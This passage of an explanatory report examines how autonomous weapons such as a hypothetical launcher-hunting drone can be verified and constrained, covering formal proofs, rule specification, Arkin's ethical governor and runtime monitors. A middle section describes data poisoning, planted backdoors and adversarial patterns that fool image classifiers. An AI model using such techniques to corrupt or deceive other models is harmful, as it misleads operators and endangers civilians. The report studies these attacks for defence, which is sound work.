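A test of another verified program, CompCert, showed that these gaps are real. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and its author proved that the translation preserves the code's meaning. John Regehr's research group fed randomly generated programs to C compilers and found 325 bugs, a few of them in CompCert. Fisher and colleagues explain that CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware, where the proof relied on assumptions. CompCert had none of the kind of bug that the group found in the core of every other compiler it tested.

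A proof also can't show that the specification is wrong. The specification above requires the reported position to be inside a box, but not that the box be the one the commander approved, so correct software could enforce an outdated one. Verified parts can also fail in combination, for instance if the navigation unit reports metres and the release logic expects feet. seL4 cautions that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties don't cover.

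HACMS excluded attackers with physical access. That made sense for a research programme, but it is a poor fit for drones, because drones crash and enemies shoot them down. The seL4 abstracts describe work on a small reconnaissance robot that soldiers throw into buildings, which an enemy could easily carry off and take apart. An enemy who extracts a drone's classifier has time to study the mistakes that the whole fleet shares.

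### PROVERS and AI help with proofs

Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* recounts that HACMS impressed Congress enough that a defence authorisation act directed DoD to study its methods. The main obstacle was labour. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 10,000 lines, a million lines would take 1,100 person-years. Experts were also scarce, with a 2006 estimate putting their number worldwide below 5,000.

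DARPA (2023) therefore announced a further programme, PROVERS, to build tools that ordinary software engineers can use. DARPA's *PROVERS* describes a 42-month effort in three phases, with its own red team. One aim is to reduce proof repair, the work of fixing a proof after the code changes. If repair took too much work, a verified weapon would either lose its proof at the first update or go without updates.

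*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports an early result from Collins Aerospace. The company's mission software, which coordinates groups of drones, ran unchanged in an isolated virtual machine on the seL4 kernel and completed a surveillance mission with a real computer board and simulated aircraft. Two of the applications had to run elsewhere because seL4's support for multiple processor cores was unfinished. The kernel guarantees which inputs and outputs the mission software can reach, but not that its plans are good.

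AI is well suited to writing proofs because the proof checker rejects any invalid step, so an unreliable assistant can waste time but can't get a false theorem accepted. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* combines a language model with conventional tools that repair rejected steps, and the system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. An earlier attempt with GPT-4 proved about 27% of a different selection of seL4 theorems, so the comparison is rough, but there is clear improvement.

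PROVERS teams are also building AI agents that draft specifications, code and tests, with a person reviewing the work at set points. Reading the specification is the most valuable part of that review when an AI has written both it and the code, because the proof checker can't establish whether the specification is the right one.

DARPA seems to go too far in claiming that it now has tools that can prove the absence of exploitable flaws across "nearly all existing and future DoD systems". In 2017, Fisher and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would ever fully verify all software, and recommended verifying the few parts that protect the rest. As proofs become easier, more parts will be verified, but DARPA's claim doesn't account for learned components, whose worst faults are not programming errors.

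### A wrong classifier in correct code

Let w stand for all the numbers inside the drone's classifier. Verified software can guarantee that the computer calculates

output = f(picture, w)

exactly as the program specifies, with numbers that no intruder has changed. A proof that the classifier is right would have to show that

f(picture, w) = what the truck really is.

Nobody can prove that a drone's neural network will identify launchers correctly in every picture, because the proof would need a mathematical definition of which grids of pixels show a launcher. Engineers train a network because they can't write that definition. The drone can mistake a crane with a folded boom for a launcher even when the kernel, the parser and the release logic all meet their specifications, and verification then guarantees that it will repeat the mistake whenever it gets the same picture.

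Engineers can sometimes prove useful properties of a neural network itself. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues did this for small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The inputs were quantities such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, so the researchers could specify how a network should respond to, say, a distant and much slower aircraft. A network that works from camera images doesn't receive these quantities as inputs, so its correct behavior is harder to specify this way.

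For images, researchers usually settle for a weaker property called local robustness. It requires that small changes to a particular picture x do not change the label:

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ whose pixels all differ from those of x by at most ε.

A proof that an image classifier gives the same label to a picture x and to every picture near it can rule out some kinds of interference, but it only establishes that the labels are consistent. If the label for x is wrong, every nearby picture gets the same wrong label.

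### Poisoned data and deceptive appearances

An enemy can exploit a classifier's mistakes without breaking into anything. One way is data poisoning, the corruption of the examples a model learns from. It can lower the model's overall accuracy or plant a backdoor of the kind that DARPA's explainable AI programme tried to detect. This can happen even if the code that trains and runs the model is perfectly secure, because the corrupted examples enter as ordinary data.

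Armed forces that collect their own images can still be exposed to corrupted data, because many developers start from a model that someone else trained on images from the internet. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have corrupted 0.01% of some widely used image collections for 60 dollars. Supply-chain control for a learned component therefore has to cover data that the weapon's maker may never have seen.

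An attacker can also change what the camera sees. A pattern designed for the purpose can make a classifier mislabel a vehicle that a person would still identify correctly. Unlike ordinary decoys, these patterns target the particular model's weaknesses. They can also produce high confidence in the wrong label, so an uncertainty estimate may give no warning.

DARPA announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019 to find defences against both routes. Its goals were a theory of what makes models vulnerable, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and realistic ways to test them. The tests seem to have been its most lasting product. By the time it ended in 2024, GARD had released a public platform for evaluating defences and a collection of about 1,000 photographs of printed patterns meant to fool object detectors.

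In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 recently published defences. The inventors had tried to test each one against attackers who knew how it worked, so better tests were badly needed. The proofs that come with some defences mostly establish local robustness, and paint or netting changes far more of the image than those proofs cover.

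DARPA's *SABER* concludes that the operational risks of these attacks "remain largely unknown". It notes that researchers have known about manipulated inputs since 2014 but have mostly tested them in much more controlled conditions than a battlefield. Dust, distance and movement may make a pattern that works in a laboratory ineffective, but they may also hide it from people who might otherwise have noticed it.

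SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a military red team for AI. The team will attack autonomous ground vehicles and then drones that could enter service within one to three years. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the system's surroundings, sensors or data links. In a DARPA statement, Bastian also worries about enemies who combine several methods. The work is far from finished, since the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year SABER contract in May 2026 that includes field tests.

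DoD already requires the armed services to make AI in weapons resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Until something like SABER produces results, it is hard to see how anyone could show that a weapon complies.

### Weapons in service and hurried patches

Most weapons run ordinary software, and many have had much simpler problems than poisoned data. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed several years of military tests in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Testers routinely found serious flaws in weapons under development, often with simple tools. Two testers got into one weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In one case, the developers had fixed only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment.

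Officials responsible for the weapons told the auditors that their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. The auditors thought the tests had probably missed many flaws because their scope was limited. Contractors have little reason to supply security that their contracts don't mention, yet the office's 2021 follow-up found that some weapons contracts still omitted cybersecurity requirements or gave no criteria for deciding whether the contractor had met them.

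Both audits predate the AI tools that now search code for flaws. One speaker in the seL4 abstracts says these tools went from producing mostly worthless reports in early 2025 to finding critical flaws a year later. Attackers can use them as well as defenders, so a flaw that might once have stayed hidden for a decade now needs fixing quickly.

Hurried fixes can cause new failures. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or a common cause. It also reported that organisations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and that the director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the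 agency's outage.

The choice is harder for weapons. If the launcher drone's radio software has a newly discovered flaw, leaving it alone may let an enemy take over the whole fleet, but a patch that nobody has tested properly could make all the drones fail at once. Separation eases this dilemma because engineers can replace the radio software without touching the verified release logic. The industrial company ABB is trying something similar with seL4 in control systems for energy and transport, so that it can update minor components without recertifying the critical ones.

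AI also writes a growing share of the code. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that new Pentagon rules on this took effect on 8 September 2026. The rules encourage AI use but class AI-generated code as "unverified input", which must go through the same reviews and security tests as human-written code. A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. Developers remain accountable for the result and must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used.

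The record should help investigators, and it extends supply-chain control to the tools that write the software. Human approval may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a reviewer who faces hundreds of plausible changes a week may come to approve them as readily as an operator confirms a classifier's labels. For small and critical parts such as the release logic, the Pentagon could also ask for a machine-checked proof. The reviewer would then read a page of specification instead of thousands of lines of code.

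## Writing mission-level constraints on area, time and targets

A reviewer has to compare the specification of the release logic with the limits the commander wants. For the launcher drone, these mission-level constraints include the 10 km by 10 km box, the 40-minute limit and the restriction to missile launchers, and they apply to one mission only.

The drone is also subject to limits from its design, such as a maximum speed or minimum altitude, and to the law of war, which no commander can relax. Both apply on every flight. Higher command usually issues rules of engagement, the orders about when units may use force, for a whole operation, and a commander can add stricter ones for a single mission. The commander's intent is the purpose behind the orders, such as stopping missile attacks on a port before a convoy arrives. Soldiers rely on it when their orders don't fit the situation, but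 a drone can't check an action against it unless somebody has turned it into rules.

Engineers can build a speed limit into the aircraft years in advance and take their time testing it, but someone has to enter the area and time limits before each flight, often in a hurry.

### What the drone needs to know

Suppose the commander's staff write the launcher mission's orders as explicit rules. The rules differ in what the drone must know to apply them:

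| Rule | What the drone must know | How it can know |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only inside the box | Position | Measurement |
| Attack only during the 40 minutes | Time | Measurement |
| Fire at most four missiles | Number fired | Measurement |
| Do not attack within 300 m of a hospital | Target's position, hospitals' positions | Measurement and a complete map |
| Attack only launchers | What the truck is | Learned component |
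| Do not attack if civilians are within 100 m | Who is nearby | Learned component |
| Do not attack if civilian harm would be excessive | Likely casualties, value of the target | Judgement |

The measurable rules suit the proofs engineers can give for the release logic, but they still need careful wording. "Inside the box" could refer to the drone, the target or the area that the explosion affects. If the software checks only the drone's own position, a drone just inside the boundary may fire at a truck in the village 300 metres beyond it. The 40 minutes are also ambiguous, because they could start at take-off or on entry to the box, and end when the missile leaves the drone or when it hits. DoD requires weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe and area, which suggests that the missile should hit before the 40 minutes end.

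In code, "attack only launchers" becomes a threshold on the classifier's confidence, so a drone can meet the coded rule and still attack something that isn't a launcher. The rule about nearby civilians is even harder to code, because it also covers people who don't appear in the drone's images, such as a family inside a house.

Measurable limits can make up for some of the classifier's weakness. If the drone fired on single flags, it would attack about 10 wrong vehicles in the full box. With four missiles it can attack at most four, however badly the classifier performs. A smaller box also makes each flag more likely to be right. If scouts have just seen a launcher in one square kilometre that also contains nine other vehicles, the classifier flags 0.95 launchers and 0.09 other vehicles there on average, so 91% of its flags are right, compared with 49% in the full box. The same classifier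 is right more often because the commander has chosen an area where a larger share of the vehicles are launchers.

### Distinction and proportionality as programming problems

*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the principle of distinction prohibits attackers from directly targeting civilians except while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. The same person can therefore be a lawful target at noon and protected an hour later, while looking identical on camera. Restricting the drone to launchers avoids much of this problem, because a launcher is a military target whoever drives it. The drone would still have to recognise civilians near the launcher.

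*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* also proposes a useful measure of how much of the decision a person has already fixed when launching the system, and applies it to AI in civilian cyber operations. For the launcher drone, the commander has fixed the type of target, the place and the time, but not which trucks it will attack.

To apply proportionality, a program would need numbers for the expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage, and a common unit for comparing them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests how language models choose military targets, takes its threshold for civilian harm from US military practice, where it is called the Non-combatant Casualty Value. With such a threshold, the release logic could apply the rule

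expected civilian deaths ≤ N,

where the commander chooses N before the flight.

A limit of N expected civilian deaths is easier to program than proportionality, but it leaves out the military advantage. Two civilian deaths might be excessive for destroying an empty launcher but not for destroying one that is about to fire at a city. The commander could set a separate N for each type of target, but a launcher loses much of its value once it has fired its missile, and the drone may not be able to tell whether it has. The estimate of civilian deaths also depends on the same cameras and learned components as the rule about nearby civilians.

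### Negative requirements

Engineers usually write requirements for what a system must do, such as finding 95% of launchers. In their US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that autonomous systems also need negative requirements, which state what the system must not do under any conditions. People can list the outcomes they refuse to accept even though nobody can list everything a learned component might do.

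Fasano and Silva's examples include forbidden types of target, areas the vehicle may not enter without authorisation, prohibited manoeuvres near sensitive infrastructure, and a requirement to abort when sensors degrade. They think defence programmes often leave such limits implicit in safety analyses or operators' procedures, where nobody formally tests them. They would derive the limits from hazard analysis, study of the mission, and legal and ethical review, and then manage them like any other requirement.

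Each negative requirement should trace back to a specific hazard and forward to the part of the system that enforces it and the tests that check it. For the launcher drone, one such trace might run as follows:

1. **Hazard:** the navigation unit drifts, and the drone attacks a truck in the village beyond the boundary.
2. **Negative requirement:** the drone shall not fire at a target whose estimated position is less than 200 metres inside the boundary.
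3. **Enforcement:** before each release, a separate program compares the target's position with the boundary.
4. **Tests:** engineers simulate flights with drifting and falsified satellite signals, and place launchers on both sides of the line.
5. **Retests:** they repeat the tests whenever someone retrains the classifier or changes the planner.

If a manager later wants to drop the 200-metre margin because it costs too many targets, the trace shows which hazard would return.

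### The sidecar

Fasano and Silva would enforce these limits with a "sidecar". The mission software, which plans and makes decisions, runs in one container (an isolated software package). The sidecar runs in another, monitors those decisions and blocks any that would break a limit. Engineers could then retrain the mission software often while the limits stay fixed.

The separation would also apply to the teams doing the work. A different contractor could write the sidecar, or the government could pay for it under a separate item in the contract, so that the team rewarded for mission performance can't quietly loosen the limits. The programme manager would certify the sidecar's constraints separately from the vehicle's performance. Separating the teams is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because a firm that wants its drone to find more launchers has a reason to prefer a lower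 threshold.

Fasano and Silva apply the framework to a hypothetical undersea vehicle, a medium to large craft that leaves from a pier and works alone for long periods. It maps the seabed, listens for sounds, and places or monitors sensors. Radio links to satellites don't work at depth and acoustic links are slow and unreliable, so no operator can supervise each decision. The vehicle's designers identify unacceptable outcomes early, including entering a restricted area, coming too close to undersea infrastructure and continuing the mission with degraded sensors. Avoiding each outcome becomes a requirement for the sidecar. Testers then simulate faults and rare situations that would be unsafe to try at sea, and check that the vehicle aborts, returns to a safe state or refuses the action.

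Fasano and Silva's framework is conceptual. They did not try it on a real programme or measure its performance or cost. They expect commanders to trust a vehicle because testers have verified its limits, without having to understand its algorithms. Verified limits would then provide some of the trust that others expect explanations to provide. This seems reasonable for a restricted area on a chart, but less convincing for a rule against attacking civilian vehicles, because the sidecar would need some way to recognise them. If it takes the label from the mission software's classifier, it will approve an attack on the mislabelled crane.

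Tests also can't show that a constraint holds "under any conditions", since even thousands of simulated missions without a violation only put an upper limit on the violation rate in similar missions. Fasano and Silva don't require the sidecar to have its own hardware. Ordinary containers share an operating system's kernel, so one flaw in the kernel could disable both the mission software and the sidecar.

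### Arkin's ethical governor

The sidecar resembles a much older design, the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin's team at the Georgia Institute of Technology built with US Army funding. The governor checks every lethal action before the drone carries it out. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes it as the work usually credited as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. Arkin was modest about the underlying theory. In a 2007 report quoted in Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), he called his first steps "very preliminary".

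The governor stores the laws of war in a long-term memory, which two people must authorise anyone to change, and the mission's rules of engagement in a short-term memory. Each rule is either a prohibition (F) or an obligation (O). Software turns sensor data and maps into statements such as "target is within the kill zone", and the governor then permits an attack only if

no F is true, and at least one O is true, and the expected harm is acceptable.

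For the last condition, the governor looks up how much collateral damage the target's military importance allows. Importance runs from 1 to 5, and damage is rated none, low, medium or high. A level 1 target permits none and a level 5 target permits any amount. The governor then searches for a weapon and a release point that satisfy the limit.

Arkin's team tested this in simulation. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The soldiers were inside the kill zone, but the governor blocked the attack because they were near a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It permitted the attack because the target was important enough to allow low collateral damage.

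Both results depend on how the programmers chose to translate the law into code. In the cemetery case, the law forbids attacks on cultural property, but the programmers wrote a stricter and arguably wiser rule that forbids attacks on anything close to it.

In the taxi case, the governor begins with the most effective weapon and tries a smaller one only if it can't find an acceptable way to use the first. In the team's invented figures, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying the convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile had a 20% chance and endangered them within 20 feet. If each shot were independent, the drone's four Hellfires would together have had a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴). Some commanders would accept 59% to spare the taxi. The governor never compares the two options, because it stops at the first weapon that meets the limit.

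The most serious objection is that the governor depends on accurate facts about the situation. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that somebody or something must classify the situation before the coded rules can apply, which is very hard when fighters wear no uniform. Arkin's team acknowledged accurate target recognition as a major assumption. They included a certainty threshold for each type of target, but a threshold is useful only if the certainty estimates are well calibrated. In both scenarios, the simulated drone had correct information about what it was observing.

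The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) adds that no known ethical governor could make the inferences needed to judge proportionality. Arkin's lookup table is not a counterexample, because a person still has to decide that a convoy is a level 2 target and that a taxi full of people counts as "low" damage.

Arkin's team later adapted the governor to monitor how patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers treat each other. It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever planned to use the military version. Arkin told Hyman, a science and technology writer, that researchers hand in such projects and hear little or nothing back.

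### Rules of engagement in logic and in plain language

Later researchers have mostly tried to write rules more clearly and check them before the mission. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates such rules into classical logic after people have removed the ambiguities. Existing theorem provers can then determine whether the rules are consistent and whether a particular outcome follows from them. *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems* (Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) presents another method, with software tools that check whether such rules are well formed.

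At the Naval Postgraduate School, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues argued in 2013 that existing approaches to mission orders were either very abstract or tied to one particular robot, and proposed checks that an undersea vehicle could make while running. Their *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Unmanned Systems* (2017) uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them, to confirm that a mission's definition makes sense. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* extends this to orders that both people and machines can read. Software checks the orders for logical coherence and the researchers then simulate them, repeating both steps until the orders are ready. The researchers applied this method to four naval scenarios of increasing difficulty.

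Other researchers leave the rules in plain language and give them to a language model. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten numbered rules of engagement for guarding a checkpoint, six marked "critical" and four "high". One language model is given the relevant rules and plans the mission, and another judges the plan. The numbering makes it easy to trace a decision to a rule. But most of the rules depend on identity, intent or the presence of civilians. No sensor measures intent, yet one rule forbids lethal force "unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence".

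Any of these systems needs to connect its rules to what its sensors detect. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) explains that this requires a comprehensive catalogue of what the sensors are likely to detect, which might include types of military vehicle, wounded people, adolescents, and buildings such as schools and power plants. Each entry is another label that a classifier can get wrong.

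### Orders as legal instruments

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture" that would register each autonomous system, link it to a responsible organisation and officer, and attach its orders as executable clauses. A planner would write a mission plan in the usual military format and pair paragraphs with precise rules. Each rule would state a condition, the act permitted or forbidden, and whom to notify. The officer's approval would activate the plan, and a permanent record would show who approved it.

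One example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in mountains where the radio link often drops. A dedicated chip inside the drone enforces four clauses by testing every manoeuvre and refusing those outside the plan, with or without a link. Headquarters checks the drone's records against two more clauses when it reconnects. If a commander cancels the mission while the drone is out of contact, the order takes effect only when the link returns. Until then, only the limits on area and time can end the drone's authority.

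For some kinds of attack, the drone would need approval from several designated officers, so that one compromised account could not authorise force. The architecture would also tie the legal review of a system to the exact version of its model, and an unauthorised update could cancel the drone's permission to act.

This would make it much easier to establish who approved what, which matters for Sparrow's worry about responsibility, but it would help less in determining whether a truck is a launcher. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal weapons to a later paper and list testing the architecture as future work.

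### A school bus enters the box

Suppose a school bus drives into the box ten minutes after launch. The commander approved the mission when the roads were quiet, and the radio link is now down. If the classifier mistakes the bus for a launcher, only the confidence threshold can prevent an attack on it. If the classifier recognises the bus, the rule about civilians within 100 metres should prevent an attack on a launcher nearby.

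That distance is too short. At 60 km/h the bus covers about 17 metres a second. If the missile flies for 20 seconds and its explosion is dangerous within 50 metres, the drone must check a radius of

17 × 20 + 50 = 390 metres.

The box holds about 10 vehicles per square kilometre. If they are scattered at random, a circle of that size contains nearly five on average, and the chance that it contains none is below 1%. A drone that kept this distance from every other vehicle would almost never fire.

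Improving the weapon eases the problem more than improving the rule would. If the missile can turn away until three seconds before impact, the radius shrinks to about 100 metres, and roughly 73% of launchers would have no other vehicle within that distance. Being able to turn the missile away would also help with the legal duty to call off an attack that becomes unlawful, but something must keep looking for the bus while the missile is in the air.

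### A launcher parks beside a hospital

The launcher remains a military target, and the hospital remains protected. The enemy probably violated the law by parking the launcher there, but the attacker must still weigh the harm to patients.

The rule against attacks within 300 metres of a hospital settles the case with little computation, since the drone only has to compare the target's position with the hospital's. But a field hospital in tents may not be on the map, and an enemy who works out the rule can park its launchers beside hospitals. The commander may then want an exception for launchers that are about to fire.

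Such an exception would let the drone judge proportionality in the situation where a mistake would be worst. It seems better for the drone to report the launcher and wait for a person to decide. If the link is jammed, the drone has to leave the launcher alone, and the commander should accept that limitation before take-off.

### Two rules conflict

Rules that only forbid attacks can never conflict with one another, because a drone that holds fire obeys them all. Conflicts begin when the orders also contain obligations. Suppose one rule tells the drone to attack any launcher that is raising its missile, and another forbids attacks within 300 metres of a hospital. The orders conflict if there is any possible situation s in which

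obliged(s) and forbidden(s)

are both true. A theorem prover can find one before the mission, such as a launcher that raises its missile 200 metres from a hospital. The commander can then add an exception to one of the rules. Arkin's governor resolves such cases automatically by giving prohibitions priority. The checkpoint rules have priorities too, but they don't settle a conflict between two "critical" rules.

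Movement is harder to constrain than firing because an aircraft in flight can't do nothing. When its 40 minutes in an area end, a drone may have orders to leave the area, stay away from a village and keep enough fuel to get home. If the only route home passes over the village, every option breaks an order. The people who write the orders must therefore rank them or check that a permitted route always exists. The drone's control software is responsible for keeping it on that route.

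Consistency is a low standard, however. An order to attack only hospitals is perfectly consistent.

### The rules omit what everyone assumed

Suppose the drone destroys a launcher, circles back and sees the wreck, which still has its long tube and eight wheels. The classifier scores it as a launcher at 99.5%. The position is inside the box, time remains and two missiles are left. Nobody wrote a rule against attacking the same launcher twice, because no soldier would have needed one, so the drone fires again and kills medics who have just arrived and whom it failed to detect.

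Consistency checks can't detect this gap because the rules don't contradict each other. Some systems, such as Arkin's governor, hold fire by default unless a rule calls for an attack. This prevents some accidents of this kind, but it fails here because a rule does call for attacks on launchers.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* acknowledges that predefined rules may not be enough when a situation changes quickly, and suggests software that retrieves further relevant rules from documents. This could help if the missing rule is written down, but much of what soldiers take for granted may not be.

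Trials with real equipment can expose some omissions. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a project whose engineers wrote 20 formal requirements for a robotic arm for catching space debris, including where to grip and how hard. Some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation did not match the limits of the physical hardware.

For the launcher drone, the staff could ask experienced soldiers to look for terrible outcomes that the written rules permit. Each one they find would become a new negative requirement, with its own hazard and tests. A smaller box and a shorter mission would also help, because fewer things that nobody thought to forbid can happen in one square kilometre and five minutes.

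## Enforcing constraints while the system is running

Even well-written rules need an onboard mechanism to enforce them, whatever the drone's planner and classifier do. Runtime assurance does this with a simple, trusted monitor that overrides an untrusted controller before it breaks a limit.

The untrusted controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016, while turning at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It could do this using only the jet's trajectory, without detecting why the pilot had stopped flying.

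### The Simplex architecture

The standard design, called Simplex, has four parts. An untrusted controller proposes commands. A fallback controller can carry out a simple safe manoeuvre, such as the F-16's roll and pull-up. A monitor predicts whether the proposed command would lead to trouble, and a switch passes on either that command or the fallback's.

The monitor has to act well before the vehicle reaches a limit. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. The monitor must therefore keep the vehicle in recoverable states, from which the fallback can still respect every limit. For a car that brakes at a rate a and is a distance d from the wall, a speed v is recoverable if

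v ≤ √(2ad).

For more complicated vehicles, the monitor can simulate the fallback during the mission. Many times a second, it does the following:

1. Predict the vehicle's state after one short step under the proposed command.
2. Simulate the fallback from that state.
3. If the simulated path respects every limit and ends in a condition the vehicle can safely maintain, pass on the proposed command.
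4. Otherwise, use the fallback's command.

This keeps the vehicle safe as long as it starts in a recoverable state. If the switch passes on the proposed command, the simulation has already shown that the next state is recoverable. If the switch uses the fallback, the vehicle follows a path that an earlier simulation found safe, so the next state is also recoverable. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

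The argument holds whatever the untrusted controller outputs, even random numbers, so engineers can retrain a neural network without repeating the proof. They do need strong evidence that the monitor, the fallback and the switch work correctly, because a fault in any of them invalidates the argument. Zheng and colleagues propose the same arrangement for vehicles that use large pretrained models, since a model's good test scores don't establish that the whole vehicle is safe.

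*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) presents a version of Simplex in which engineers don't have to prove the fallback controller safe in advance, because the monitor checks the fallback's proposed paths during operation. If the fallback can't find a new safe path, the vehicle follows the last one that passed the check.

The monitor is also software and can contain bugs. NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers, and a compiler turns them into C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that proves that the C code behaves like the original monitor. The tool uncovered memory errors in the generated code and a sign function that returned 1 for zero instead of 0, which matters because many monitors compare a margin with zero.

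Users may switch off a monitor that intervenes too often. One pilot told the developers of the F-16 system that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do this. The developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and designed the system to act within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment.

### A fence for a vehicle that can stop

A switch can make control jerky as it flips between two controllers. Control barrier functions offer a more gradual method. Engineers define a number h that is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The rule is

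dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive rate that the engineers choose. In words, h may not fall faster than α times its current value. A vehicle far from the limit can approach it quickly, but one at the limit can't go any further. Even if the vehicle always uses its full allowance, h shrinks as h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

Suppose a vehicle drives along a straight road with a fence at 10 km. If x is its position in metres, then h = 10,000 − x, and h falls at the vehicle's speed v towards the fence. The rule becomes

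v ≤ α(10,000 − x).

With α = 0.1 per second, the vehicle may approach the fence at up to 100 m/s at 9 km, 10 m/s at 9.9 km and 1 m/s at 9.99 km. It may drive away from the fence at any speed. A safety filter applies the rule by choosing the permitted command closest to the controller's command. For example, the filter leaves a command to approach at 60 m/s unchanged at 9 km but reduces it to 10 m/s at 9.9 km.

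The vehicle also needs strong enough brakes. At the highest permitted speed, it has to decelerate at αv, which is 10 m/s² at 9 km. If it can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 1,250 metres to stop from 100 m/s and ends up 250 metres beyond the fence, even though its speed at 9 km was within the limit.

Engineers can fix this by choosing a smaller α. If the top speed is 100 m/s, α = 4/100 = 0.04 keeps the required braking within 4 m/s². But the vehicle must then start slowing 2.5 km from the fence, twice its minimum stopping distance. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* that simply capping the commands at what the vehicle can do loses the formal guarantee.

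### A fence for an aeroplane

An aeroplane can't stop at a fence, so it must turn away. Its pilot also controls its position less directly. A roll command changes the bank angle, the bank gradually changes the heading, and only the change in heading affects how fast the aircraft approaches the fence. The commands therefore don't appear in dh/dt, and the simple rule can't be used to choose between them.

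Molnar and colleagues explain that engineers can apply the rule to an extended function instead:

h_e = dh/dt + αh.

This function is positive while the aircraft is approaching slowly enough for its distance from the fence, so it gives an earlier warning than h. It still needs careful design, because otherwise the filter may use only some of the controls, for example braking without rolling into a turn.

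The geometry shows why heading matters. In a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, the turning radius is

R = V² / (g tan φ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the launcher drone flies at 50 m/s and banks at 45°, its radius is about 255 metres. Flying straight at the fence, it must start the turn at least that far away, plus the distance it covers while rolling. If it approaches at an angle of 30° to the fence, it needs only about 34 metres. The same position can therefore be safe on one heading and too late on another.

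After turning, the drone needs somewhere to stay. It often circles, which requires a space about 510 metres across, clear of hills and other aircraft. Near a corner of the box, turning away from one side can take the drone across the other. If separate monitors handle each limit, the system usually follows the most urgent one, and Hobbs and colleagues note that an aircraft might avoid the ground this way and then cross a fence. A combined monitor can look for a manoeuvre that stays within both limits, but it costs more to build and takes longer.

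### Guardrails on a fighter jet

The best flight evidence comes from VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Their system, Guardrails, supervised a human pilot in 14 tests over five flights in September 2024.

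The fallback was a level 180° turn. The software repeatedly simulated this turn from the jet's current state and found the smallest safety margin m that the jet would have. It then mixed the pilot's command with the fallback's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, with λ = e^(−βm).

λ is close to 0 when the margin is large, so the pilot flies the jet normally, and it reaches 1 when the margin falls to zero, which gives the fallback full control. The constant β determines how early the software intervenes. Guardrails limited the g-load by simply capping the command.

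The researchers told the pilot to try to break the limits:

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
| 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling and dive through the floor | The altitude stayed within the limits, with some bouncing |
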